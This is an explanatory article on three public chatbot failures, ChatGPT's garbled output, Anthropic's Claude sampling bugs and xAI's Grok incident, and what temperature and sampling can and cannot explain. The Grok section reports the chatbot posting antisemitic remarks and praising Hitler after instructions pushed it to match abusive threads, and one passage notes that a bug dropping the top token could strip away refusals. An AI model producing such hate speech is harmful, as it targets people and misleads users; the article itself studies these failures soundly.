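### When ChatGPT and Claude produced nonsense

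Companies sometimes publish an explanation after a chatbot fails in public. These explanations are good evidence that the failure happened, and they give the company's view of the cause. They rarely include the number of bad answers, and they cannot show what a different temperature would have done unless the company reran the same requests at that temperature.

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users meaningless strings of words. In its incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI traced the failure to a bug introduced by a software change meant to improve the user experience. Some of the small programs that do the model's arithmetic gave wrong results on certain arrangements of graphics chips, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers to stand for its tokens. OpenAI had fixed the problem by the next day.

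Users received incoherent answers, but OpenAI mentioned no harmful ones and no change to the model's training or instructions. The fault was in the system that generates text from the model. OpenAI's account is too brief to tell whether the arithmetic errors affected the logits or only the choice of tokens from them. OpenAI did not say how many answers were garbled.

Anthropic gave more detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), published after weeks of complaints about Claude's answers. In one issue, which was unrelated to sampling, the company's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 16 percent of that model's requests in the worst hour. The other two issues were faults in how Claude's servers generated tokens.

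The first of these began on 25 August 2025, when a misconfigured server occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some got obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on 2 September.

Lowering the temperature does not fix this kind of fault. Suppose an error raises the logit of "sick" in the five-token example from 0 to 3. Its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.51, making it the most likely token. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise that probability further, to 0.75, and greedy decoding would choose the token every time.

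The other fault lay in the sampling step itself. Its history, as Anthropic tells it, went like this:

1. In December 2024, engineers found that the software for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. They added a workaround.
2. They later traced this to rounding. Two parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision, and so could disagree about which token ranked first.
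3. In August 2025 they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary.
4. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For some batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.
5. Engineers replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly slower.

Anthropic confirmed that the second bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to two other models. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. The company's routine tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake.

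Dropping the most probable token has the same effect as banning it. If that token would have started a refusal, the model might be left with only compliant openings. Anthropic described poorer answers but not harmful ones, so this remains a possibility in principle. Still, a refusal depends on the sampling software working correctly as well as on training.

The December bug also shows that a temperature of zero does not guarantee the top-ranked token, since the software sometimes chose another token at that setting. But Anthropic gave no failure rate for either token-generation fault, so readers cannot use its account to compare the risk with that of ordinary random sampling.

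### When Grok wrote fluent hate speech

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to public posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". These posts were coherent, and many answered what users had asked.

In an apology on X four days later, xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and had restored old instructions. Under these instructions, Grok was not afraid to offend people who are "politically correct", and was to reflect the tone and context of a post in its reply and write engaging replies like a human's. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its values and to repeat hateful views that users had already expressed in the same thread. The company removed the old code and said the underlying language model was not the cause.

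The instructions made relevance and harmlessness conflict. If a chatbot has to match the tone of an abusive thread, an abusive reply fits the request better than a polite one. xAI didn't mention sampling in its explanation. A lower temperature could have made the hateful replies more common if they were the most probable replies, or rarer if they were improbable ones. Readers can't tell which they were from the posts, which don't include the probabilities.

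The evidence for the role of the instructions is better. xAI said it had run several experiments, removing parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible for the hateful replies. Such comparisons can identify a cause, but the company did not publish the test prompts or the rates of hateful replies with and without each line. It reported no similar test of temperature.

xAI's account explains what changed on the night of 7 July, but the instructions may not have been the only thing that failed. They did not call for praise of Hitler, and a model with stronger safety training might not have matched the tone of an extremist thread. A filter on the finished replies could also have blocked some of the posts before they appeared.
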